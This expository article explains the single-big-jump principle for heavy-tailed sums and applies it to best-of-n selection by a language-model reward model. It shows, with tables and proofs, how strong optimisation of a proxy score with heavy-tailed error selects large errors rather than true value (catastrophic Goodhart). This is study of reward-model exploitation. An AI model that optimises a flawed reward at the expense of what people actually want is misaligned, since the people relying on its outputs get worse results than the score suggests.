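# The single-big-jump principle for a proxy score made of true value plus heavy-tailed error

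## Choosing the best-scoring candidate when scores contain errors

The single-big-jump principle is a result in probability theory about sums of independent random quantities. For many distributions in which extreme values are not especially rare, an extremely large sum is almost always due to one extremely large term, with the other terms of ordinary size. In *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013) build the theory of such distributions on this principle and apply it to queues and to the ruin of insurers.

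The principle also applies to the common practice of picking the best of several candidates by an inexact score. The score is the sum of the candidate's true value and the measurement error, so an extremely large top score may be due to the error alone.

### True value, error and proxy score

Let V stand for the true value of a candidate, meaning whatever the person choosing wants the candidate to have. Nobody observes V directly. The chooser sees a proxy score U and ranks the candidates by it. The error X is the proxy score minus the true value, so that

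U = V + X.

Written this way, the equation holds for any score, good or bad. Drawing conclusions from it requires assumptions about how V and X vary across candidates.

Suppose a foundation gives its only scholarship to the applicant with the highest mark in an entrance test. V is how well prepared an applicant is, on the scale of the marks, and X is the combined effect of lucky guesses, poor sleep and marking errors. The top mark will usually belong to someone who was both well prepared and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, after the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the error is normally distributed. The winner's true value is then predictably lower than the winning score, but still higher than it would be without selection. They hold that every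 inexact measure produces this shortfall.

In the AI case, a language model writes n answers to the same question. A reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements to rate answers, gives each one a score, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. This method improves answers without retraining but uses more computation per question. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default recipe for improving a model's answers at the time of use. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that choosing the highest-scoring answer would be the best possible strategy if the reward model were perfect. In practice, the reward model always has some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also writes the learned reward as V + X, and attributes the error to insufficient data, human biases and other factors.

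### Best-of-n and the 1-in-n score

Both cases are instances of best-of-n, which draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes this procedure for language models, with the n answers drawn independently from one distribution. Independence means that one candidate's value and error carry no information about another's, which is a natural assumption for answers that a model samples separately.

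The simplest results also assume that a candidate's error is independent of its true value, so that excellent candidates are no more prone to large errors than poor ones. This assumption is harder to defend. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas consider people who rate research plans written by an AI. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to rate, so the spread of the true value V and the spread of the error X would grow together.

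The winning score can be compared with the 1-in-n score, t_n, which a single candidate's score exceeds with probability 1/n. Among n candidates, an average of one scores above t_n, and for large n the probability that at least one does is about 63%. When scores follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), t_n is 2.33 for n = 100 and 3.72 for n = 10,000. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) note in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean* that the ratio of the mean of the best of n such scores to t_n tends to 1 as n grows. The mean is slightly higher than t_n, at 3.85 for n = 10,000.

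### Light and heavy tails

How fast t_n grows with n depends on the tail of the distribution. The tail function of a random quantity X gives the probability P(X > x) for each level x. Only the upper tail matters here, because the selector picks high scores. X is light-tailed if some decaying exponential bounds its tail function, so that P(X > x) ≤ c·e^(−λx) for some positive c and λ and for every x. It is heavy-tailed if no decaying exponential does. Foss and colleagues start from a different condition, that the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every λ above zero, and prove that the two are equivalent.

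Some writers use "heavy-tailed" only for quantities with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal distribution, but the definition above includes it. Practically every heavy-tailed distribution used in applications is also subexponential, which means, roughly, that the sum of two independent draws is twice as likely as a single draw to exceed a very high level.

The probability that a power-law quantity exceeds a high level x falls like x^(−α), where a smaller index α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides this probability by about 2^α, however high x already is. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a normal quantity that is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean a less than 1% chance of being at least 5 above. By contrast, a quantity with the tail function 1/(1 + x)² that exceeds 4 has a 69% chance of exceeding 5.

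The last three columns of the table give t_n for scores that follow each of five common distributions. In the table, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x.

| Distribution | Tail function for x > 0 | Tail | t_n, n = 100 | t_n, n = 10,000 | t_n, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1 − Φ(x), close to e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)) for large x | light | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
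| Exponential | e^(−x) | light | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is standard normal) | 1 − Φ(ln x) | heavy | 10.2 | 41 | 116 |
| Stretched exponential, exponent ½ | e^(−√x) | heavy | 21 | 85 | 191 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 1/(1 + x)² | heavy, power law | 9 | 99 | 999 |

Each step to the right multiplies the number of candidates by a hundred. Each step adds 4.6 to t_n for exponential scores. For normal scores, the first step adds 1.4 and the second adds 1.0, while for the Pareto distribution each step multiplies t_n by about ten. With 100 candidates, t_n is much larger for the stretched exponential than for the Pareto distribution, but the Pareto overtakes it as the number of candidates grows. Calling one tail heavier than another compares them only at very high levels, which a real selection among a few dozen candidates may never reach.

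An error that is the product of several factors can have a heavy tail even if each factor has a light one. For example, Foss and colleagues show that the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, as is the product of three independent normal variables.

A reward model that reads texts of limited length can produce only finitely many scores, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed when its values become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

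### A scorer that glitches once in a hundred times

Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution and that the error X is zero for 99% of candidates. For the other 1%, a glitch adds at least 10 to the score. The probability that a glitch exceeds x is 10/x for every x ≥ 10, so half of all glitches exceed 20 and one in ten exceeds 100. Above 10, X therefore has a power-law tail with index 1. Glitches do not depend on a candidate's true value.

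A candidate without a glitch has less than one chance in three million of scoring above 5. For practical purposes, any candidate with a glitch beats every candidate without one, so the winner is correctly scored only if none of the n candidates has a glitch. The probability of this is 0.99^n. The winner is then the candidate with the highest true value. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a numerical reference page, lists the mean of that highest value as 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.04 for thirty.

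If any candidate has a glitch, the winner is the one with the glitch, or usually the one with the largest glitch if there are several. Good candidates are no more likely to have glitches than bad ones, so this winner is close to a random draw, which has a mean true value of 0. The winner's overall expected true value is therefore about 0.99^n times the mean true value of the best of n candidates.

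| Candidates (n) | Chance of at least one glitch | Mean of the best true value | Winner's expected true value, glitching scorer | Winner's expected true value, scorer with standard normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.04 | 1.51 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.51 | 0.92 | 1.77 |
| 300 | 95% | 2.88 | 0.14 | 2.03 |

The figures for the glitching scorer are slightly too low because they leave out the small advantage that better candidates have when two or more candidates have glitches. Including it would add about 0.02 at n = 100 and 0.04 at n = 300, which doesn't change the pattern. Adding candidates helps at first, because the best true value rises and a glitch is still unlikely. The expected true value of the selected candidate peaks at 1.53 with 23 candidates. After that, each extra candidate lowers it more by making a glitch more likely than it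 raises it by improving the best true value. With 300 candidates, the result is barely better than choosing at random.

An ordinary check of the scorer would hardly reveal the problem. When two candidates are drawn at random, the scorer picks the better one 99% of the time, because it goes wrong only when a glitch occurs, and even then it is right about half the time by chance. Gui and colleagues criticize the way developers evaluate reward models for the same reason. The usual measures, such as accuracy on pairs of answers, average over the whole range of scores, while best-of-n selects from the very top. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution close to half the time, and in the example that top 1% consists almost entirely of glitches.

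Suppose that two scorers give the same expected true value at every rank except within the top fraction δ of the scores. If true values lie within a fixed range, the expected true values of the two scorers' top choices from n candidates differ by at most nδ times that range. A fault in the top 1% thus has little effect on a choice among three or four candidates, but it can dominate once n approaches 1/δ, or 100. A trial run with ten candidates would reveal little about the fault's effect with three hundred.

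The last column of the table describes a scorer whose error follows a standard normal distribution, independent of true value. Practically every score is wrong, typically by as much as the candidates themselves differ. On average, exactly half of any score is true value, so the winner's expected true value is the expected highest true value among n candidates, divided by √2. This scorer does worse than the one that glitches when there are ten or thirty candidates, but far better when there are a hundred, and it keeps improving as more are added.

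Which scorer to trust with a large pool depends on the expected true value of a candidate given its proxy score, E[V | U = s], known as the calibration curve. The share of wrong scores and the accuracy on random pairs are not enough to decide. For the scorer with normal error, the curve is a straight line that keeps rising. For the glitching scorer, it rises faster at first, since a candidate who scores 3 has a true value of 3, but a candidate who scores 30 has a true value close to 0. Both scorers add an independent error to the same true values, so the question is which properties of V and X determine whether a very high score indicates a high true value or only a large error.

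## Why one term accounts for a large heavy-tailed sum

How large sums arise is easiest to work out when the terms are independent and follow the same distribution. The true value and error in a proxy score usually follow different distributions, but a variation of the same argument covers that case.

### The sum and its largest term

Let Y₁, …, Yₖ be independent, nonnegative random variables with the same distribution. Let S be their sum, M their maximum, and T(x) = P(Y > x) the tail function of a single term.

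If one term exceeds x, so does the sum, because the other terms cannot bring it back down. The sum therefore exceeds x at least as often as the largest term does:

P(S > x) ≥ P(M > x).

The largest term stays at or below x only if all k terms do, so

P(M > x) = 1 − (1 − T(x))^k.

When T(x) is small, the probability that at least one of the k terms exceeds x is close to kT(x). With five terms and T(x) = 0.001, it is 0.00499 instead of 0.005. The difference arises because two terms occasionally both exceed x.

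For large x, then, the sum S of k terms exceeds x at least about k times as often as a single term does. For some distributions it does so far more often, because several moderately large terms can add up to more than x. The single-big-jump principle holds when such combinations become negligible, so that P(M > x) / P(S > x) tends to 1 as x grows, where M is the largest term. The number of terms is fixed here, because a sum of ever more terms can also become large through many small contributions.

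The ratio P(M > x) / P(S > x) is the probability that some term exceeds x, given that the sum does. The table gives this ratio for sums of two terms.

| Distribution of each term | Tail function | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 2 | 1/(1 + x)² | 84% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Stretched exponential, exponent ½ | e^(−√x) | 82% | 87% | 97% |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

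For exponential terms, P(S > x) is (1 + x)e^(−x) and P(M > x) is only about 2e^(−x), so the ratio P(M > x)/P(S > x) falls towards zero as x grows. For the two heavy-tailed distributions the ratio rises towards 1, but slowly for the stretched exponential. A single stretched-exponential term exceeds 100 only about once in 22,000 draws, and even that far into the tail, 13% of sums above 100 contain no term above 100. In most of those cases one term lies between 84 and 100, so it still makes up most of the sum.

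### Subexponential distributions

The exact condition for a distribution on the non-negative numbers to be subexponential is that

P(Y₁ + Y₂ > x) / P(Y₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The inequality above makes 2 the smallest possible limit. The condition is stated for two terms, but Foss and colleagues prove that it implies a limit of k for sums of any number k of terms. Conversely, if the limit is k for at least one k ≥ 2, the distribution is subexponential.

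Equivalently, given that Y₁ + Y₂ exceeds x, the probability that Y₁ alone exceeds x tends to one half as x grows. The same is true of Y₂, and the probability that both exceed x tends to zero. When x is large, a sum above x therefore almost always has exactly one term above x.

A distribution on the non-negative numbers is subexponential if the probability that the sum of two independent draws exceeds x, divided by the probability that a single draw exceeds x, tends to 2 as x grows. Foss and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed distribution on the non-negative numbers, this ratio keeps returning to values near 2, however large x gets. Such a distribution can therefore fail to be subexponential only if the ratio also keeps moving away from 2. For exponential terms with mean 1, which are not heavy-tailed, the ratio is 1 + x and grows without limit.

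### The proof for a Pareto tail

Pick a threshold h no larger than x/2. If both terms are at or below h, their sum cannot exceed x. So a sum above x requires either one term at or below h with the other making up the rest, or two terms that both exceed h:

P(Y₁ + Y₂ > x) = 2·P(Y₁ ≤ h and Y₁ + Y₂ > x) + P(Y₁ > h, Y₂ > h and Y₁ + Y₂ > x).

In the first probability on the right, the second term must exceed x − Y₁, which lies between x − h and x because Y₁ is at most h. This probability is therefore at least P(Y₁ ≤ h)·T(x) and at most T(x − h).

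For the Pareto distribution with index 2, let x = 10,000 and h = 100. Then P(Y₁ ≤ h) is 0.9999 and T(9,900) is 1.02 times T(10,000). Each of the two cases with one small term therefore contributes between 0.9999 and 1.02 times T(x), and together they contribute about 2T(x).

The remaining case is two terms above h. If their sum exceeds x, at least one of them exceeds x/2, while the other exceeds h. The probability of this is at most 2·T(x/2)·T(h). Halving x multiplies this Pareto tail by less than 4, so the bound is below 8·T(h)·T(x), or 0.0008·T(x) in the example. So fewer than one in 2,500 sums above 10,000 contain two terms above 100.

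To complete the proof, let h grow more slowly than x, for instance as √x. Then T(x − h)/T(x) tends to 1 and T(h) tends to 0, so the limit is 2. For a Pareto tail with a different index α, the factor 4 becomes 2^α and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

The calculation also gives the distribution of the smaller term. For any fixed level a, the probability that Y₁ ≤ a and the sum exceeds x is close to P(Y₁ ≤ a)·T(x). So when Y₂ is the large term, Y₁ approximately follows its usual distribution, which is why the smaller term is called "ordinary".

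### Long tails

The proof used two facts about the Pareto tail. T(x − h) is close to T(x), and two large terms together are much rarer than one term above x. A distribution is long-tailed if it has a version of the first property, namely that for every fixed y,

T(x + y) / T(x) → 1 as x → ∞.

A long-tailed quantity that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by any fixed amount as well. For example, a quantity that exceeds 100 has a 95% chance of exceeding 101 if it follows a stretched exponential distribution with exponent ½, and a 98% chance if it follows a Pareto distribution with index 2. An exponential quantity with mean 1 that exceeds x has only a 37% chance of exceeding x + 1, however large x is.

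For a long-tailed distribution, there is always a threshold h that grows without limit but slowly enough for T(x − h)/T(x) to tend to 1. The two cases with one small term then contribute 2T(x), as before. Foss and colleagues prove that the distribution is subexponential if and only if the remaining case, where both terms exceed h, is negligible compared with T(x).

The distribution determines how large the smaller term can be without affecting the calculation. For a power-law tail, the term only has to be small compared with x. For a stretched exponential with exponent b, it must be small compared with x^(1−b), which is a much stricter requirement. Raising the level from 10,000 to 11,000 lowers the tail probability by 17% for the Pareto distribution with index 2, but by 99% for the stretched exponential with exponent ½. Raising it from 10,000 to 10,010 lowers the stretched exponential's tail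 probability by 5%.

### Distributions that break the pattern

Every subexponential distribution is long-tailed, and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. Neither statement holds in reverse, although the counterexamples are unusual.

A distribution whose tail function halves at every power of two and is flat in between is heavy-tailed but not long-tailed. The payoff in the St Petersburg game has this distribution. A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads and receives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, depending on the number of tosses. At x = 2ⁿ, the sum of two payoffs exceeds x about four times as often as one payoff does, because a payoff of exactly 2ⁿ exceeds x only when another payoff is added to it. One payoff still makes up nearly the whole sum, so the distribution fails the definition of subexponentiality only because of the gaps between possible payoffs. Multiplying each payoff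 by a random factor drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 closes the gaps and makes the distribution subexponential.

The second counterexample, which is long-tailed but not subexponential, is harder to construct. Foss and colleagues join together stretches of exponential decay, each with a slower rate than the one before. The falling rates make the distribution long-tailed. But each stretch is so long that, within it, the probability of getting a large sum from two moderately large terms is not negligible next to the probability of getting it from one very large term, as with an ordinary exponential distribution. In their construction, the first stretch ends where the tail probability is e^(−2), the second where it is about e^(−17), and the third where it is about e^(−39,000,000). No data set could distinguish such a distribution from one with a smoother tail.

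A long-tailed distribution is subexponential if doubling x never reduces the tail function by more than some fixed factor. Most power-law tails meet this condition. The lognormal and stretched exponential distributions fail it, because doubling x reduces their tails by an ever larger factor as x grows, but a different argument shows that they are subexponential too.

Errors can be negative, unlike the terms considered so far, and the limit of 2 is then not enough to make a distribution subexponential. For example, a quantity with the tail function e^(−x)/(1 + x)² is light-tailed, and the sum of two draws exceeds a very high level about four times as often as one draw does. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) from every draw lowers that factor to 2, but the tail is still light. Foss and colleagues, who give this example, therefore require a distribution with negative values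 to be long-tailed as well. An equivalent definition replaces all negative values with zero and then applies the original definition. Whether an error is subexponential thus depends only on its upper tail.

### One jump or an even split

The family of tails T(x) = e^(−x^b) shows when one term accounts for most of a large sum. A smaller b means a heavier tail, and b = 1 gives the exponential distribution. If two such terms add up to 25, one may be near 25 and the other near zero, or both may be near 12.5.

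We can compare the two routes by taking minus the natural logarithm of each probability. An event becomes about 2.7 times rarer each time this value increases by 1, and adding the values for independent events gives the value for all of them happening together. The value for a term exceeding x is x^b.

| Exponent b | One term above 25 | Both terms above 12.5 | More likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
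| ½ | 5 | 7.07 | one jump |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | tie |
| 2 | 625 | 312.5 | even split |

With b = ½, one particular term is about 8 times as likely to exceed 25 as two terms are to both exceed 12.5. For a total of 100, the negative log-probabilities are 10 for the single jump and 14.1 for the even split, so the factor grows to about 63. In general, splitting a total evenly between k terms multiplies the negative log-probability of a single jump by k^(1−b), which is above 1 when b is below 1 and below 1 when b is above 1. If ten terms share a total of 25 equally, the negative log-probability is 15.8 for b = ½, compared with 5 for a single jump. For b = 2, it is 62.5, compared with 625.

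If the probability that a term exceeds x falls roughly as exp(−x^b), a large sum is more likely to come from one large term when b < 1 because x^b grows more slowly as x increases. With b = ½, the first 12.5 units of a term add 3.54 to x^b and the next 12.5 add only 1.46, so extending a term that is already large reduces the probability less than enlarging a second one. With b = 2, the first 12.5 units add 156.25 and the next 12.5 add 468.75, so the total is more likely to be spread across terms.

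An uneven split is also less likely than a single jump. If b is below 1 and the smaller term contributes y, the split's negative log-probability is at least (1 − b)·y^b higher than that of a single jump. A large contribution from the smaller term is therefore rare, however large the total is. Foss and colleagues use this inequality to prove that stretched exponentials are subexponential.

At b = 1, every split of a given total between two terms is equally likely. The range of possible splits grows with the total, so the sum of two exponential terms is 1 + x times as likely as one term to exceed x. A tail only slightly heavier than exponential can already be subexponential, such as one with tail function e^(−x/ln x) at high levels.

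Foss and colleagues illustrate the change with a figure. They fix the total of two terms, first at 10 and then at 25, and plot how the first term's share of the total varies. Writing d for the total and z for the share, the curve they plot is proportional to

[z(1 − z)]^(b−1) · exp(−d^b·(z^b + (1 − z)^b)).

For b = ½, the curve is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle, and the difference is larger at a total of 25 than at 10. For b = 1, it is flat at both totals. For b = 2, it has a single peak at ½, which is narrower at 25.

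According to the formula, with b = ½ one term makes up more than nine tenths of the total in 59% of cases when the total is 10, in 69% when it is 25, and in about 88% when it is 100. With b = 1 the figure is 20% at every total. With b = 2 this practically never happens, and at a total of 25 each term's share is between 45% and 55% in almost 99% of cases. So with b = ½ one term often dominates a sum of 25, but there are many exceptions, and the limiting statement becomes accurate only at much higher totals.

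### The principle's history and its competing definitions

Foss and colleagues credit Chistyakov with introducing the class of long-tailed distributions, though not its name. He needed it for branching processes, models of populations whose members each leave a random number of offspring. Teugels published *The Class of Subexponential Distributions* in 1975. "Subexponential" originally meant that a tail falls more slowly than any exponential, but probabilists now reserve the word for the narrower class that satisfies the limit of 2. Some statisticians use it for nearly the opposite, a tail that falls at least as fast as an exponential.

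In physics, *Single-big-jump principle in physical modeling* (2019) describes the big-jump principle as well established for independent, identically distributed terms, and reformulates it for processes with correlations, memory and finite cutoffs. Applications include laser cooling and Lévy walks, which are random motions with occasional very long steps.

The single-big-jump principle has no agreed definition, as Lehtomaa (2018) points out in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*. Some writers use the name whenever one term dominates a sum, while others restrict it to subexponential distributions or their generalizations. Lehtomaa proposes studying the dominance directly through one term's share of a fixed total, the same quantity as in the figure.

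He distinguishes two limiting behaviours as the total grows. In the first, the share tends to either 0 or 1, with probability one half each. In the second, it tends to one half. Neither occurs for gamma distributions, whose densities are proportional to x^(a−1)e^(−x), because the share has the same distribution at every total.

Under mild additional conditions, one term dominates a large sum if the logarithm of the density curves upwards at high levels, and the terms share the sum equally if it curves downwards. This generalises the argument based on the negative logarithm of the density, which curves downwards where the logarithm curves upwards.

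The criterion does not match the division between heavy and light tails. Lehtomaa compares two densities, one proportional to e^(−x−√x) and the other to e^(−x+√x). Both are light-tailed, and the first has the lighter tail. Yet one term dominates a large sum of two terms under the first density, while both contribute equally under the second. The linear part of the exponent is the same however the total is divided, so the more likely division depends on the square root. For a total of 100, the exponents under the first density add up to −110 for one jump and −114.1 for an even split, which makes one jump more likely. Under the second, they add up to −90 and −85.9, which makes the even split more likely.

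Lehtomaa argues that each term's share of the sum describes the single-big-jump phenomenon better than membership of the subexponential class does. But the share omits the smaller term's absolute size, which matters for a score made of value and error. Under the density proportional to e^(−x−√x), a single term has a mean of 0.65. When two such terms have a very large sum, the mean of the smaller one approaches 6, about nine times its ordinary value, yet this is a negligible share of a total of 10,000. The sum also exceeds a very high level about 8.8 times as often as a single term does, so the distribution is not subexponential.

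In the subexponential case, a large sum does not imply that the smaller term is larger than usual. If the smaller term is a candidate's true value and the larger one is the error, the winner is therefore no better on average than a random draw, rather than much better. This conclusion requires both that one term dominates the sum and that the error has the long-tail property, which makes the probability of a huge error almost the same whether the true value is high or low.

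## When the error has the heavier tail

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, X is subexponential, and V has a lighter tail than X, meaning that P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows. Normal true values with power-law errors meet these conditions, as do exponential true values with lognormal errors.

### True values behind a huge score

The argument for two identical terms needs only small changes. As before, we use a threshold h that grows slowly with t to separate the ways the score U can exceed t.

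If V is at most h, the error X must make up nearly all of the score, and the probability of this is again close to P(X > t). If X is at most h, V must exceed t − h. The probability of that is negligible compared with P(X > t − h), and therefore with P(X > t).

That leaves the case in which V and X both exceed h. Beyond h, the tail of V is only a small fraction of the tail of X. This case is therefore even rarer than two independent errors that both exceed h and add up to more than t, which is already negligible for a subexponential distribution. Adding up the cases gives

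P(U > t) / P(X > t) → 1 as t → ∞.

A huge score is thus about as common as a huge error. As with two identical terms, it also follows that, for any fixed level a,

P(V ≤ a | U > t) → P(V ≤ a).

At very high thresholds, the true values of the selected candidates follow nearly the same distribution as those of the whole pool.

The table shows how this happens when true values are exponential with mean 1 and errors have the tail function 1/(1 + x)² for x > 0.

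| Threshold t | P(U > t) / P(X > t) | Mean true value when U > t | Share of these candidates with V > t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.36 | 57% |
| 4 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 1.09 | 1.09 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.02 | practically 0 |

A threshold of 4 more than doubles the mean true value. A large true value can still plausibly explain a high score there, since V exceeds 4 in 1.8% of cases and X does in 4%. At a threshold of 10, V exceeds the threshold in 0.005% of cases and X does in 0.8%, and most of the gain has disappeared. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the same rise and fall. As selection becomes stricter, it increasingly picks out large errors, and the expected true value falls in absolute terms.

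### Theorem 5: the mean returns too

A distribution can return to its original form while its mean does not, because a few enormous true values may keep the mean up. Kwa and colleagues rule this out in their Theorem 5. Most of their paper concerns the training of language models, but for this theorem they model selection as a threshold: the selector accepts any candidate that scores at least t, without preferring one accepted candidate to another. They make three assumptions about independent V and X:

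- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p above 1, t^p·P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0, which makes enormous true values too rare to affect the mean.

When the error has a heavier tail than the true value V, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as the threshold t on the proxy score U increases. Very strict selection on the proxy score therefore gives about the same average true value as no selection, a result known as catastrophic Goodhart.

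For the proof, they assume that V has a density f(v). Given a score above t, the density of V is proportional to f(v)·Q(v), where

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The weight Q(v) measures how much a true value of v helps a candidate pass the threshold, compared with a true value of 0. If Q(v) were 1 for every v, selection would leave the distribution of V unchanged. But Q never decreases as v grows, so selection always favours better candidates to some degree. The proof must show that this preference becomes too weak to affect the mean. Kwa and colleagues divide the possible true values into four regions, using a slowly growing threshold h. Their illustration uses t = 25 and h = 4.

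| True value | Range in the illustration | Why selection barely changes its contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| At most −h | below −4 | Such poor candidates are rare, and they need an even larger error to pass. |
| Between −h and h | −4 to 4 | The tail of X is so flat near t that Q(v) is close to 1. |
| Between h and t − h | 4 to 21 | V and X would both have to be moderately large, which is much rarer than one huge error. |
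| Above t − h | above 21 | The tail of V is so much lighter that an error of this size is far more common. |

Nearly all candidates fall between −h and h, where the flatness of the tail matters most. With the Pareto error from the previous table and t = 25, Q rises from 0.75 at v = −4 to 1.40 at v = 4. When t is 1,000, it rises only from 0.992 to 1.008 over the same range.

The published proof has a gap in the region between h and t − h. Kwa and colleagues replace every true value there with the larger number t, so they need t times the region's probability to be negligible. To show this, they treat t·P(V > z) / P(X > z) as bounded for all z above h. But their assumptions bound only z·P(V > z) / P(X > z), and z can be as small as h, which may be far smaller than t.

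The theorem still holds. We can weight each positive true value v by its own size instead of multiplying by t, which gives a new density proportional to v·f(v). The calculation that Kwa and colleagues use for true values above t − h shows that the tail of this density is also negligible compared with the tail of X. The earlier argument about two terms that both exceed h then applies to the new density, so the region's contribution to the mean vanishes.

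### Theorem 6: light-tailed errors

Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail falls so steeply that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio stays at 37%. When the condition holds, E[V | U > t] grows without limit for every independent V with a finite mean and no upper bound, even if V has a much lighter tail than X.

The proof compares two groups of candidates, those with a true value below some level c and those with a true value above c + 1. To score above t, candidates below c need an error of more than t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for candidates above c + 1. Among those who pass, the ratio of the lower group to the upper group is therefore at most

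[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor tends to 0 and the second does not depend on t, so the lower group becomes negligible. Selection also favours the better candidates within that group, so very low values of V cannot keep the mean down. The mean therefore ends up above c, whatever c is. For example, if V and X are both standard normal, there are 37 times as many candidates with V below 1 as with V above 2. Among those who score above 10, there is fewer than one with V below 1 for every hundred with V above 2.

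Exponential errors lie between the two theorems. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1, then as the score grows, the distribution of V given the score tends to a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Selecting for high scores therefore raises the expected true value, but never above 1, however high the threshold.

Theorem 6 needs more than a light tail, because the tail could fall in widely spaced jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, points out that the conditional mean may then have no limit. Suppose that X takes only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^(−x), and that V is standard normal. Candidates who score above 1,064 almost always have an error of 1,024 and a true value above 40. But those who score above 1,100 almost always have an error of 2,048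 and an ordinary true value, because a true value of 76 is even less likely than the larger error. As the threshold increases, the expected true value repeatedly rises and collapses, with ever higher peaks.

### Selection with independent errors is never worse than random

Under Theorem 5, selection loses its benefit but does no harm. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof that selection does no harm for any independent V and X, whatever their tails, as long as V has a finite mean.

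Fix the error at some value x. A candidate with this error scores above t exactly when V > t − x. Removing all true values below a cut-off can only raise the mean of those that remain, so

E[V | V > t − x] ≥ E[V].

V and X are independent, so knowing the error does not otherwise change the distribution of V. The inequality therefore holds for every x, and averaging over the errors of the candidates who pass gives E[V | U > t] ≥ E[V].

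The proof extends to best-of-n. A candidate wins by scoring higher than its best rival, so the rival's score replaces t. For any fixed rival score and error, the winner's expected true value is at least E[V], so the average over all cases is too. If the size of the error depends on the true value, this argument fails and the winner can be worse than a random draw.

The guarantee covers all candidates above a threshold together, but not candidates with one particular score, even a high one. For example, the scorer described earlier is exact for 99% of candidates and adds a glitch of at least 10 for the rest. A candidate who scores exactly 9 almost certainly has a glitch, since a standard normal true value of 9 practically never occurs. The glitch added at least 10, so the true value must be −1 or lower, and averages about −1.5. All candidates who score above 9, taken together, still do no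 worse than average.

### What one unit of true value is worth

The calibration curve E[V | U = s] follows from Bayes' rule. Given the score s, the probability of a true value v is proportional to its prior probability times the density of the error at s − v. A candidate with one more unit of true value reaches the same score with one unit less error, so the shape of the curve depends on how much more likely the smaller error is.

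In their preprint, Gui and colleagues measure this with the slope of the negative log-density of the error,

ψ(x) = −(d/dx) ln p(x),

where p is the density. When ψ changes slowly, reducing an error of size x by one unit makes its density about e^ψ(x) times as large. If V lies within a fixed range, the behaviour of ψ at high levels determines where the calibration curve ends up.

| Error | ψ(x) for large x | Expected true value at very high scores |
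|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | x/σ², grows without limit | approaches the highest possible true value |
| Laplace, scale b | 1/b, constant | settles between the mean and the highest possible true value |
| Power law, index α | about (α + 1)/x, falls to 0 | returns to the mean |

The Laplace distribution is an exponential distribution extended to both sides of zero, with density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b). Lognormal errors and stretched exponential errors with an exponent below 1 behave like power-law errors here, because their ψ also falls to zero.

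For Laplace errors, every extra unit of true value multiplies a candidate's relative probability by e^(1/b), however high the score is. The calibration curve therefore levels off at

E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)], with λ = 1/b.

If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.58 for b = 1, only slightly above the mean of 0.5. For b = 0.1 it is 0.90. A more precise scorer has a higher plateau, but scorers plateau at any level of precision.

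The effect is easiest to see when V is either 0 or 1, with even odds. An answer to a mathematics problem that is either wrong or right has this form. A candidate with score s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s, so

P(V = 1 | U = s) = p(s − 1) / [p(s − 1) + p(s)].

The table gives this probability for three kinds of error. The power-law error has a density proportional to 1/x⁴ for x above 1, so its tail index is 3.

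| Score | Power-law error, index 3 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |

At a score of 5, a normal error of 4 is 90 times as likely as one of 5, so the candidate is almost certainly right. For the Laplace error, this ratio is 2.72 at every score in the table. For the power-law error, it is (5/4)⁴, or 2.44, at a score of 5. At a score of 100 it falls to (100/99)⁴, or 1.04, so errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely and the score hardly helps to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

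At a score of 3, however, the power-law scorer is more informative than the Laplace scorer.

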